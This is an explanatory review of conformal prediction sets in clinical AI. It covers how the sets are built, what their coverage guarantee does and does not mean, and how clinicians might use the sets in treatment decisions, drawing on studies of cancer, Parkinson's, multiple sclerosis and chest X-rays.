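# Prediction sets in clinical AI: when showing several candidate diagnoses helps clinicians and when it adds burden

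## What is a prediction set, and why show one to a clinician?

A prediction set is a group of labels that a machine-learning model returns for one case instead of a single answer. In medicine, the labels are usually diagnoses. A statistical procedure adjusts the size of the set so that it contains the true diagnosis at a rate chosen in advance, such as in 90% of patients. Researchers have built prediction sets for scans, tissue slides and skin photographs, partly because a single diagnosis doesn't show how close the next most likely one was. Few of these researchers have yet shown the sets to clinicians.

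Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026), in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, describe a model that used scanned tissue slides to classify a patient's breast cancer into one of four subtypes. The subtypes depend partly on HER2, a protein on tumour cells that several drugs target. The model gave HER2-low a probability of 0.368 and HER2-negative, the patient's recorded subtype, 0.364. Software that reports only the most probable label would have wrongly reported HER2-low, which would have made the patient seem eligible for a drug meant for HER2-low disease. The prediction set that the researchers computed from the same probabilities contained HER2-low, HER2-negative and indeterminate, leaving out only triple-negative. Hu and colleagues interpret this set as a reason to run more HER2 tests before choosing a treatment.

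Each label in the set is a candidate. A set with one candidate is a singleton, and a set with every possible label is a full set, which always contains the true label but rules nothing out. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label. Whoever sets up the system chooses the error rate, α, which is the share of cases in which the set may miss the true label. The target coverage is 1 − α. Hu and colleagues used an α of 0.10, for a target of 90%. They used conformal prediction, which calculates a cut-off from past cases with known labels. For this patient, any subtype with a probability of at least 0.14 entered the set.

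The 90% is an average over many patients, not a guarantee for the set on the screen, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. It is also easy to misread a set of two diagnoses as meaning that the patient has both, or that the two are equally likely.

### Three kinds of output

The simplest output is the top-1 label, the model's most probable answer. A top-k list gives the k most probable labels, with k the same for every patient, so its length carries no information about the case. A top-2 list for the breast cancer patient would have contained HER2-low and HER2-negative, one of which happens to be right, but a patient with an unmistakable tumour would also have had two labels. A conformal prediction set varies in length, and is meant to be short when the model separates the labels well and long when it does not.

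In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) compared conformal sets with top-3 lists on three nonmedical tasks: naming everyday objects in awkward photographs, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and sorting proper names into types. They measured how often the top-3 list missed the correct label, then tuned the conformal sets to the same error rate. The top-3 lists contained the correct label in 94.4% to 98.3% of test cases. The conformal sets did slightly worse, at 91.8% to 98.2%, but averaged only 1.68 to 2.49 labels. They also give the designer more control over errors, because the designer sets the error rate in advance instead of choosing a list length and then measuring how often the list misses. However, the designer learns the lengths of the conformal sets only afterwards, and some may be unwelcome.

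### The case for sets

Advocates make several claims for prediction sets, and some have better evidence than others. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers scored sets with a statistical guarantee against recorded labels, with no clinician using them.

The simplest reason to show a clinician a prediction set is that it can include the true diagnosis when the model's top label is wrong. This matters most for rare conditions, because a model can miss nearly every case of one and still have high overall accuracy. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (Bi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used data from 3,434 people in a Canadian research network. Of these, 83% had Parkinson's disease, 12% were healthy, and 5% belonged to an "atypical" group, mostly of disorders that resemble Parkinson's. The model's top label was right for 89.29% of test records overall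 but only 10.33% of the atypical ones. Sets built from the same probabilities included the atypical label for 98.05% of the atypical records, with an average length of 1.846 labels out of three.

That gain came with a drop in how often the sets included Parkinson's disease for people who had it, from 98.63% to 93.08%. This happened because each diagnosis had its own cut-off, and even the most probable label could fail to reach it. A high inclusion rate can also be uninformative. Bi and colleagues merged the sets from 21 analyses into longer lists, which included the atypical label for every atypical case. But that label appeared in 97.51% of all the merged lists, so a clinician would learn almost nothing from seeing it there.

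Another claim is that the length of a set shows how uncertain the model is. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, using 438 small image tiles from cervical smears, each labelled by four experts. They compared the number of candidates in each set with the number of different labels the experts had given. Agreement ranged from 57.53% to 92.92%, depending on the model and the type of conformal method, so length did track ambiguity, in some systems very well. But length was a poor guide to whether an image was unfamiliar. When the researchers gave the models images of bone marrow, which none of them had been trained on, the sets grew longer for only one model out of three. The other two could still produce short sets for these images.

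Prediction sets also resemble the differential diagnosis that clinicians already use, which is the list of possible explanations they are weighing for a patient's condition. *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* (2025), an account from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, gives the example of a chest X-ray, on which fluid around the lungs can look very much like material inside them. A clinician reading that X-ray would probably want to consider more than one possibility. But the resemblance may be only in format. Hagos and colleagues found that the sets exactly matched the experts' collected labels for about a third of tiles, and often added classes that no expert had chosen. This comparison is harsh, because the experts agreed only modestly and each gave a single label, so their pooled labels show the range of opinion across a panel rather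 than one doctor's differential. Still, the extra classes are a problem if readers assume that every candidate is there for a good medical reason.

Finally, a set leaves the choice to the clinician. Cresswell and colleagues consider this both desirable and necessary, because real decisions usually require a single course of action, which a set does not supply. Hullman and colleagues suggest that a set could also help by directing the doctor's attention. In their example, a telehealth doctor has a few minutes for each skin photograph, and the conditions that come to mind may depend on which patients the doctor happened to see recently. A short list could correct for that. But they also note that a set doesn't indicate which candidate is more credible, so the doctor needs their own strategy for choosing among them.

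### What clinicians said they wanted

*Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) reviewed the field and found 14 papers on clinical applications, most of them done without input from practising clinicians. In the same period, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) did interview four clinicians, with between 5 and 20 years of experience, for *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*. Four interviews are too few to show what the profession wants, but they changed how the researchers judged their prediction sets.

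Lu and colleagues drew two uses for prediction sets from the conversations. The first is ruling out a dangerous condition. Before giving TPA, a drug that dissolves clots, a stroke team has to know from the CT scan that the patient is not bleeding into the brain, and a set that leaves out bleeding would support giving the drug. The second is ruling in a dangerous condition, as in emergency triage, where the aim is to notice patients who may have something serious and see them sooner.

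The researchers then tested both uses on a collection of 16,577 skin photographs covering 114 conditions, 11 of them malignant. For ruling in, they used only the malignant cases and counted a set as correct if it contained the true condition. For ruling out, they used only the other cases and counted a set as correct if it contained none of the 11 malignant conditions. An extra candidate can only help a set pass the ruling-in test and can only hurt its chance of passing the ruling-out test, so a set length that suits triage may be useless to someone who needs to rule out cancer.

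One of the clinicians did not want radiologists overwhelmed with figures such as 83% or 87%, which is consistent with the case for showing a plain list of diagnoses. Two would have hidden the output altogether when the model's confidence was low. A prediction set does nearly the opposite, since it is meant to be longest and most conspicuous in those cases.

### The rescue rate

The study with the breast cancer patient provides recent evidence in favour of sets. Hu and colleagues measured how often the set still contained the true label when the top-1 label was wrong. This rate, which they call the rescue rate, was 79.7% across four classification tasks and all their models.

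| Task | Possible labels | Top-1 accuracy | Coverage | Average set size | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer subtype | 4 | 64.1% | 90.2% | 2.00 | 72.6% |
| Breast cancer, loss of heterozygosity (a genetic marker) | 3 | 59.6% | 90.2% | 1.99 | 75.7% |
| Lung cancer, tumour site | 3 | 44.4% | 91.5% | 2.51 | 84.8% |
| Lung cancer, biopsy site | 3 | 45.6% | 93.1% | 2.55 | 87.3% |

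The number is less impressive than it sounds because, as the table shows, there were only three or four labels to choose from. On the lung tasks, the sets contained more than 2.5 of the three labels on average, so they ruled out little. Several of the labels are also not diagnoses, since the biopsy-site task is to identify which part of the lung the tissue came from.

The rescue rate also follows almost mechanically from coverage and accuracy. If every set includes the model's top label, the covered cases are those the model got right plus those the set rescued, and so

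rescue rate = (coverage − top-1 accuracy) ÷ (1 − top-1 accuracy).

For the biopsy-site task this gives (0.931 − 0.456) ÷ 0.544, or 87.3%, and the same calculation reproduces the other three rates to within rounding. With coverage held at 90%, the rescue rate is about 82% for a model that is right 45% of the time and 50% for one that is right 80% of the time. The less accurate model has the higher rate because it makes more errors that a set can rescue.

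More importantly for clinical use, the rescue rate measures only the model's output, and no clinician took part in the study. A doctor shown the three-label set for the breast cancer patient might order the extra HER2 tests, as Hu and colleagues expect, might pick HER2-low anyway, or might have reached the right subtype without any software. Only experiments with clinicians can show which of these would happen.

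A set that contains the true diagnosis can still be followed by a harmful decision, which coverage alone would not reveal. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a melanoma sent to routine follow-up even though melanoma was in the set. Li and Yu tested rules that chose an action automatically from each set, with no doctor involved. On chest radiographs, an existing rule took no action in 4.68% of abnormal cases. Adding a penalty for harmful actions reduced this to 0.54%, but led to more actions that the researchers scored as unnecessary or expensive.

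### The worry on the other side

A prediction set can be too long to use. Gauthier, a doctoral researcher at the French institute Inria, imagines a model that returns 15 possible diseases to keep 99% coverage, when about five would have been enough for 98%. The doctor in the example has too little time and money to follow up all 15. The MIT account gives a more extreme example from outside medicine, a set of 200 species for one animal photograph. Long sets take attention to read, and in a clinic each added candidate may also lead to a test.

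A short set carries a different risk, because it can reassure people when it is wrong. A set with only one candidate would look to a clinician like the most certain answer the system can give. At 90% coverage, one set in ten on average omits the true diagnosis, and the rate can be higher for particular diseases or groups of patients. Bi and colleagues tried a variant of their method that produced shorter sets. For 24 test records of people with Parkinson's disease or an atypical disorder, it returned "healthy" as the only candidate. It also returned 298 sets that named only the atypical group, and 180 of those were wrong.

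## How is a prediction set built, and what does its guarantee mean?

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed conformal prediction in the 1990s. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a calibration set of past cases that have known diagnoses and were not used to train the model. A model usually gives the right diagnosis a higher probability in cases it trained on than in new ones, so a cut-off computed from training cases would be too strict for new patients.

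Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure for a model that gives every possible label a probability:

1. Run the model on the n cases in the calibration set.
2. Give each case a score of 1 − p(true label), where p(true label) is the probability the model gave to the diagnosis the patient really had. A score near 0 means that the model was confident and right. A score near 1 means that it gave the true diagnosis almost no probability.
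3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the cut-off, q.
4. For a new patient, compute 1 − p for every possible label, and put into the set each label for which the result is no greater than q. In other words, a label enters if its probability is at least 1 − q.

For Hu and colleagues' breast cancer patient, the minimum probability of 0.14 corresponds to a q of 0.86.

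### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases and chooses an error rate of 0.10. The position of the cut-off is (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, every label with a probability of at least 0.20 enters the set. If the hospital instead chooses an error rate of 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the minimum probability falls to 0.07.

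The table applies both cut-offs to three invented patients. The model gives each of six diagnoses a probability, and the table leaves out those with a probability of zero.

| Patient | Probabilities, highest first | Labels in the set at 90% | Labels in the set at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91, 0.06, 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.45, 0.30, 0.21, 0.04 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0.19, 0.18, 0.17, 0.16, 0.15, 0.15 | 0 | 6 |

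The higher target does not change the prediction sets for patients A and B. Patient C's set goes from empty to including every diagnosis the model can output, and neither set would help a clinician.

A study of multiple sclerosis shows the same trade-off in real records. In *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, Parakkal Sreenivasan, Vaivade and colleagues (2025) used a Swedish registry to classify each hospital visit by disease phase, either relapsing-remitting or the later, progressive phase. They tested their prediction sets on 28,323 visits, without clinicians using them. When they raised the target from 93% to 99%, the number of wrong single labels fell from 2,073 to 382, while the number of sets with both labels rose from 150 to 5,001. Of the 4,851 visits that gained a second label, 1,691 had previously had a wrong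 single label, but 3,160 had had a correct one that the hospital would give up.

### Why the true label gets in often enough

The coverage guarantee depends on how the score for the new patient's true diagnosis ranks among the calibration scores. If that diagnosis were known, its score would join the 99 calibration scores to make 100. If the new patient comes from the same stream of patients as the calibration cases, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, it is no greater than the 90th smallest calibration score, and the set includes the true diagnosis. Nobody has to know which diagnosis is true, because the procedure includes every diagnosis that scores at or below that cutoff.

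For any number of calibration cases, the same argument gives

coverage ≥ ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ ÷ (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The "+ 1" counts the new patient. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula picks the 91st smallest score, which gives a coverage of 91 ÷ 101, or 90.1%. The 90th would give only 89.1%. If no two scores are equal, coverage can't exceed the target, 1 − α, by more than 1/(n + 1), which is about one percentage point in this example.

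The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case wouldn't change their joint distribution. This assumption can fail if, for example, the calibration cases come from a different hospital. The standard method also assumes a finite, known list of labels, as *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) points out. If a patient has a disease that isn't on the list, no prediction set can contain it.

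The argument doesn't require an accurate model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, presents the method as requiring no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The sets are then random selections of labels, but they are large enough to reach the target coverage. A developer who reports 90% coverage has therefore shown that the calibration worked, but not that the model is good, because a poor model can reach the same coverage with larger sets.

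### Empty sets

The guarantee allows for empty sets like Patient C's. An empty set always misses the true diagnosis, so it counts towards the 10% of cases that the hospital has agreed to miss. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) proves that if the probabilities are correct, a single probability threshold gives the smallest sets on average for a given coverage. Empty sets are a side effect of keeping the average set size low. They tend to appear when the permitted error rate is high, when the classes are easy to tell apart, or when a case fits none of the known classes.

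These causes have little in common, so a clinician can't tell from an empty set what went wrong. A longer set usually means the model is less certain, but here the patient it is least certain about gets the shortest set.

The easiest repair is to add the model's top label whenever a set would be empty. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) reports the effect on a molecule dataset with two possible labels. Without the repair, 2.6% of sets were empty and coverage was 90.6%. The repair raised coverage to 93.0%, so the added label was right in about nine out of ten of the empty cases. Those cases were evidently easy. For patient C, the added label would have a probability of 0.19, and the clinician would see a singleton that looks exactly like patient A's. I think that would be worse than an empty set.

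Sadinle and colleagues prefer to lower the thresholds step by step until every case has at least one label, because this can give several plausible candidates where the simple repair gives only one. Parakkal Sreenivasan and colleagues instead treat an empty set as a sign that the model can't make a valid prediction, which amounts to deferring the case to a human. This never came up in their study, since none of their sets was empty at 93%, 95% or 99%. A designer can also produce empty sets on purpose. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a system that returns an empty set when a separate detector finds an input too unlike the familiar ones. The designer chooses how often the detector may wrongly reject an ordinary case, such as 5% of the time.

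### Adding up probabilities: APS and RAPS

Patient C has an empty set because the plain method applies one threshold to every patient. A label can easily reach 0.20 when one diagnosis stands out, but not when six diagnoses share the probability almost equally. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) addresses this with a different score, now known as adaptive prediction sets (APS).

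If a model's probabilities were exactly right, a designer who wanted 90% coverage could list the labels from most to least probable and stop once their probabilities added up to 0.90. Real probabilities are not exactly right, so the designer uses the calibration cases to find the total at which 90% of the lists contain the true label.

Suppose the total probability must reach 0.94. Patient A's top label has a probability of 0.91, so the set also includes the second label, which brings the total to 0.97. Patient B's set reaches 0.96 with three labels. Patient C's first five labels add up to 0.85, so the set includes all six. The sets now have two, three and six labels, where the plain threshold gave one, three and none. Patient C now looks like a difficult case, but patient A's set has gained a label with a probability of 0.06.

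APS produces longer sets, but *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that it tends to spread coverage more evenly between easy and hard cases. Romano and colleagues tested this on simulated data with ten labels by measuring coverage in the slice of cases where it was worst. With the plain threshold, coverage in that slice was well below the 90% target, even when they supplied the true probabilities. With APS, it was close to 90%, even when a trained model estimated the probabilities.

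The original APS also has a random step, which can bring empty sets back. Romano and colleagues give the example of three labels with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a target of 50%. The top label alone would give 60% coverage, so the procedure drops it one time in six, leaving an empty set, to bring coverage down to exactly 50%. This kind of empty set comes from an easy case, which would explain why the top label was so often right for the molecules. In a clinic, the random step could give two identical patients different sets. Developers usually leave it out, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, and without it APS always returns at least one label. *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025), a study of particle physics data, accordingly describes APS sets as never empty.

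APS sets can become very long when there are many labels. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With one of their models, the sets averaged 19 labels at 90% coverage. They traced the length to the hundreds of labels with tiny probabilities, whose order is mostly chance. If the true label ranks far down among these in some calibration cases, the running total has to reach a high threshold in every case, which adds many unlikely labels to the sets.

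Their solution, regularized adaptive prediction sets or RAPS, makes it harder for low-ranked labels to enter. Leaving out the random step, a label's score is

total probability down to and including the label + λ × (rank − k), with the last term counted only when the rank is greater than k.

The designer chooses λ and k. If k is 5, the first five labels get no penalty, the sixth gets a penalty of λ and the seventh gets 2λ. The designer computes the cut-off after adding the penalties, so the guarantee still holds. On ImageNet, the average set shrank from 19 labels to 2. Cresswell and colleagues used RAPS for their conformal sets.

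A medical model with four or six possible diagnoses has no such tail and would probably gain much less. The penalty also has a drawback in medicine, because it makes the set less likely to include diagnoses that the model ranks low, and a rare disease may well be one of them.

### Sets for grades of severity

Some medical labels have a natural order. Spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal that can compress the nerves, may be absent, mild, moderate or severe. If a model gives these grades probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.10, a threshold of 0.20 produces a set containing "absent" and "moderate" but not "mild", which makes little sense as a range of severity.

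Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz (2022), in *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging*, built prediction sets that never skip a severity grade. Their procedure starts with the most probable grade and repeatedly adds the more probable of the two grades next to the set until the total probability passes a calibrated cut-off. The sets are never empty because they always include the most probable grade.

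They tested the method on 6,093 gradings from the MRI scans of 409 patients. At a 90% target, the sets had 90.1% coverage and contained 1.28 grades on average. The plain threshold had 90.0% coverage and the same average set size, and the two methods nearly always returned identical sets. The model was accurate and had only four grades to choose from, so it almost never gave high probabilities to two grades with a gap between them. Requiring the grades in a set to be contiguous should matter more on scales with more grades.

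### What the guarantee covers

All these methods guarantee marginal coverage, meaning that the target of 1 − α applies to an average over both which patient arrives next and which past cases are in the calibration set. Hullman and colleagues describe the guarantee as what to expect over unlimited new cases if someone kept drawing fresh calibration sets. A hospital draws only one calibration set, so its long-run coverage will be somewhat above or below the target. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 88% to 92%.

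The "true" labels are also only as accurate as the records they come from. In the stenosis study, software extracted the grades from keywords in radiologists' reports, so the guarantee applied to what the radiologist wrote, which may differ from the actual condition of the patient's spine.

The 95% guarantee describes how often prediction sets turn out to be right. It does not give the probability that a particular patient's set is right, though even specialists sometimes write as if it did. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose 95% set contains diseases B and D, and says there is a 95% probability that he has one of the two. Elsewhere, the article describes the guarantee correctly.

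The three invented patients show why the coverage target is not the chance that a particular patient's set contains the true diagnosis. At the 90% target, patient C's set is empty, so that chance is zero. At the 95% target, patient C's set holds all six diagnoses, so the chance is 100% if the list is complete. For patients A and B, the chance depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are. If they were exactly right, patient A's single label would be correct with a probability of 0.91, and patient B's three labels would include the true diagnosis with a probability of 0.96.

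The gap can be much larger for whole groups. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. If the sets always contain the true label for the first group and never for the second, coverage is exactly 90%. A doctor who tells someone in the second group that their set has a 90% chance of containing the true label is wrong, because the chance is zero. Real differences are smaller but still matter. In the stenosis study, coverage was 98.6% at the highest of the spinal levels examined, where narrowing was rare, and 83.2% at the level where narrowing was most severe on average.

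Hullman and colleagues found medical papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. They compare this to the common mistake of thinking that a 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. The multiple sclerosis study also uses the phrase "individualized diagnostic uncertainty" in its title. Each visit gets its own set, but the 93% coverage is an average across all visits. The errors were unevenly spread, with 118 patients (3.3% of those in the test) accounting for 56.8% of the visits that the system wrongly labelled as progressive. Parakkal Sreenivasan and colleagues think that many of these patients had progressed before their doctors recorded it. Either way, a patient whose predictions repeatedly disagree with the record is not getting 93% coverage.

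### Why no method can promise this for every patient

A doctor would prefer a guarantee for each patient. Statisticians call this conditional coverage. It requires the set to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α for every combination of patient characteristics, such as age, symptoms and test results. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why this cannot be achieved without further assumptions about the data.

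When a patient's data include continuous measurements, such as blood pressure, the calibration set will almost never contain anyone with exactly the same values. Evidence about this patient then has to come from similar patients, which requires assuming that similar patients tend to have similar outcomes. A method that makes no assumptions has to allow for the possibility that this exact combination of values is an exception, so it can't safely rule anything out. For diagnoses, Sadinle and colleagues note, it has to return the full list of labels every time. For numerical predictions, such as a future blood pressure, it has to give ranges of infinite average length.

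Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then affect at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if they all fell in the same tenth of the population, they would affect only 5% of that tenth. But such a high target makes the prediction sets very large. With the 99 calibration cases of the worked example, the threshold would be the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so every set would include every label. For numerical predictions, Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this crude one.

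Researchers have therefore tried weaker guarantees. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several attempts to relax the requirement or add assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Designers can also guarantee coverage only for groups they name in advance, such as age bands. According to Hullman and colleagues, this takes more data than a guarantee for the average patient.

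## What can a clinician infer from a set?

A prediction set of {A, B} doesn't show which diagnosis is more likely, or by how much. Hullman and colleagues argue that this leaves the best use of a set undefined. Calibrated probabilities match how often each diagnosis turns out to be right, so a doctor who has them can pick the treatment with the best average result. There is no equivalent rule for using a set alone, so the choice depends on what the doctor believes about how the software makes sets and on which mistakes matter most. Most of the evidence on this question is mathematical or comes from computer tests that apply decision rules to sets that have a statistical guarantee, without involving clinicians.

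### Same set, different treatment

Suppose the cut-off is 0.20, as at the 90% target in the earlier worked example, and the model considers three diseases.

| | Disease A | Disease B | Disease C | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | {A, B} |
| Patient 2 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.04 | {A, B} |

Suppose also that treating for B is worthwhile when its probability is above 0.30. Thresholds like this come from a formula that Pauker and Kassirer introduced in 1975 and that Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate in *The threshold model revisited*:

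treatment threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + benefit ÷ harm).

The benefit is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and the harm is how much it hurts a patient who doesn't. A treatment threshold of 0.30 means the ratio of benefit to harm is 7 to 3. If the model's probabilities are right, the average net benefit of treating Patient 1 is 0.45 × 7 − 0.55 × 3 = 1.5. For Patient 2 it is 0.21 × 7 − 0.79 × 3 = −0.9, so treatment does more harm than good on average.

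A doctor who relies only on the set has to treat both patients or neither. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, treating everyone gains 0.3 per patient, while treating only those like Patient 1 gains 0.75. Replacing the probabilities with the set therefore loses more than half of the possible gain.

### Ways to use a set

Hullman and colleagues formalise several strategies for using a set. A doctor with only the set to go on would do best by knowing how often each diagnosis was right among past patients with the same set. In the example, B would have been right for 33% of patients with {A, B}, which is just enough to justify treating them all. But the number of possible sets doubles with every diagnosis the model can output. With 20 diagnoses there are more than a million possible sets, and most would have few or no past patients. A doctor who had these frequencies would also not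 need the coverage guarantee.

A more realistic doctor might form a diagnosis first and then check whether it is in the set. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports that some participants in an online experiment on labelling photographs described doing this. In Hullman and colleagues' version, the doctor starts with their own probabilities, assigns 1 − α to the diagnoses in the set as a group and α to all the others, and keeps the proportions within each group. Suppose the doctor starts with 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C. After the doctor sees {A, B} at a 90% target, these probabilities become 0.54 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.10 for C.

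These beliefs rest on two mistakes. The doctor has treated an average over many patients as the chance that this set is right, and has assumed that the possible sets never overlap, although a model can return {A, B} for one patient and {B, C} for the next. Even if the beliefs were sound, A would still be one and a half times as likely as B, as it was before the doctor saw the set, so the set would not help the doctor decide between them.

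Another strategy is to choose only among the candidates. This saves attention, which may help a lot when there are hundreds of possible diagnoses and each takes time to consider. However, the doctor will be wrong whenever the true diagnosis is outside the set.

A doctor who chooses this way may also assume the candidates are equally likely. With {A, B}, the doctor gives disease B a probability of 0.50 and treats both patients. With four candidates, the doctor would give B a probability of 0.25 and treat neither, even if the model's probability for B had stayed at 0.21.

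### Guarding against the worst case

The last strategy is to find each action's worst possible result across the candidate diagnoses and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. With {A, B}, the largest possible loss from treating for B is 3, if the patient has A. The largest possible loss from not treating is 7, if the patient has B. A doctor following this rule therefore treats both patients, which is right for Patient 1 and, on average, wrong for Patient 2.

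In effect, the doctor now treats for B whenever its probability reaches the cut-off of 0.20, rather than the treatment threshold of 0.30. If the hospital raised its coverage target and the cut-off fell to 0.07, the doctor would start treating at 0.07, even though the treatment's benefits and harms had not changed.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) defend the rule for decision makers who want to guarantee the best possible minimum result in at least 1 − α of cases, rather than the best average result. In finance, this goal is known as optimising value at risk. The coverage guarantee provides such a minimum because, whenever the true diagnosis is in the set, the result of the chosen action is no worse than its worst result across the candidate diagnoses. They prove that if the decision maker has only the set, and α is below 0.5,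 no other rule guarantees a better minimum across all the situations that the coverage guarantee allows.

Treating Patient 2 makes sense for a doctor who wants to limit the loss for at least 90% of such patients. Without treatment, 21% of them lose 7, so the limit can't be lower than 7. With treatment, nobody loses more than 3. This doctor would make the same decision whether the probability was 0.45 or 0.21, so the set leaves out nothing the doctor needs.

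Kiyani and colleagues also prove that a decision maker with this goal can do as well with prediction sets as with the true probabilities. The proof starts from the best policy that full knowledge would allow. For each patient, it forms the set of all diagnoses for which the policy's chosen action reaches its guaranteed floor. These sets contain the true diagnosis at least 1 − α of the time, so they are valid prediction sets, and applying the worst-case rule to them gives a policy that is just as good. However, such sets have to be designed around the consequences of each action, so the theorem doesn't cover a set like {A, B} that comes from a plain probability cut-off.

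They tested the approach on a public collection of chest X-rays, using scores that they had drawn up with the help of AI:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Choosing the action with the highest expected score, based on recalibrated probabilities, gave the highest average score but led to no action in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. Applying the worst-case rule to specially designed sets reduced that share to below 10% at an α of 0.02 and lowered the average score by less than 5%.

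That looks like a good trade, but the model was probably part of the problem. With these scores, "no action" can beat additional testing only when the probability of a normal X-ray is above about 54%. The model must therefore have rated "normal" as the most probable class for most of the COVID-19 cases, and a better model would have made fewer of these mistakes under either rule.

### When is a clinician in that position?

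*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes two situations that suit worst-case reasoning. Malaria can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that they want to be nearly certain of cancer before giving it to someone with a suspicious lung lesion. Under the worst-case rule, clinicians would treat for malaria if it is in the set and hold off on chemotherapy if the set includes anything harmless. A stroke team is in much the same position as the doctor considering chemotherapy, because it must exclude bleeding before giving a clot-dissolving drug.

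The rule fits less well when the harms of acting and not acting are closer in size, as with disease B. A doctor who applies it to many such patients will overtreat a large number of them to prevent moderate harm to a few.

The rule can also be too relaxed. If malaria has a probability of 0.10 and the cut-off is 0.20, malaria isn't in the set, and the rule gives no reason to treat it. Wang and Dobriban (2026) address this in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*. They take the goal to be a low average loss, and assume the worst that the guarantee permits: a probability of 1 − α on the worst diagnosis inside the set and α on the worst one outside it. The loss to minimise becomes

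worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

with the second term counted only when the loss outside is greater.

Suppose the harm from sending a patient home is at most 7 if the diagnosis is in the set but 100 if it is not, and the harm from admission is at most 8 either way. Under the original rule, the doctor sends the patient home because 7 is less than 8. With α at 0.10, the corrected figure for sending the patient home is 7 + 0.10 × 93 = 16.3, which is more than 8, so the doctor should admit the patient.

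Wang and Dobriban repeated the chest X-ray test with the losses for severe mistakes multiplied by ten. The method of Kiyani and colleagues did much worse as α grew, while the corrected method stayed stable and nearly eliminated the worst mistakes. The correction assumes that each patient's set has at most an α probability of missing the true diagnosis, but the sets in the experiments guaranteed this only on average across patients.

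Another difficulty is that a guarantee can hold on average while failing often for patients who get a particular treatment. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) address this in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*. Suppose 900 patients get monitoring and 100 get surgery, and the result falls below the promised floor for 45 patients in each group. The overall failure rate is 9%, so a 90% guarantee holds, even though the result fell below the floor for 45% of the surgery patients.

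Zhu and colleagues therefore require the guarantee to hold separately for each action. This is harder than making it hold for a group defined in advance, such as an age band, because the sets determine who gets surgery. Changing the sets to make the guarantee hold for surgical patients also changes which patients get surgery. In borderline cases, the method may return a longer set or default to a safer action.

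### Would probabilities be better?

For a doctor who wants the best average result, calibrated probabilities are more useful. They distinguish Patient 1 from Patient 2, and they work for any balance of benefit and harm. Software can also compute a set from the probabilities but can't recover the probabilities from the set.

Calibrated probabilities are hard to get because, as Hullman and colleagues note, the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of diseases. To check a forecast such as 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 for three diseases, a hospital needs many past patients who received roughly that forecast. If it rounds every probability to the nearest 10%, there are 66 possible forecasts for three diseases and 92,378 for ten. Split conformal prediction estimates only one number, the cut-off, however many diseases there are.

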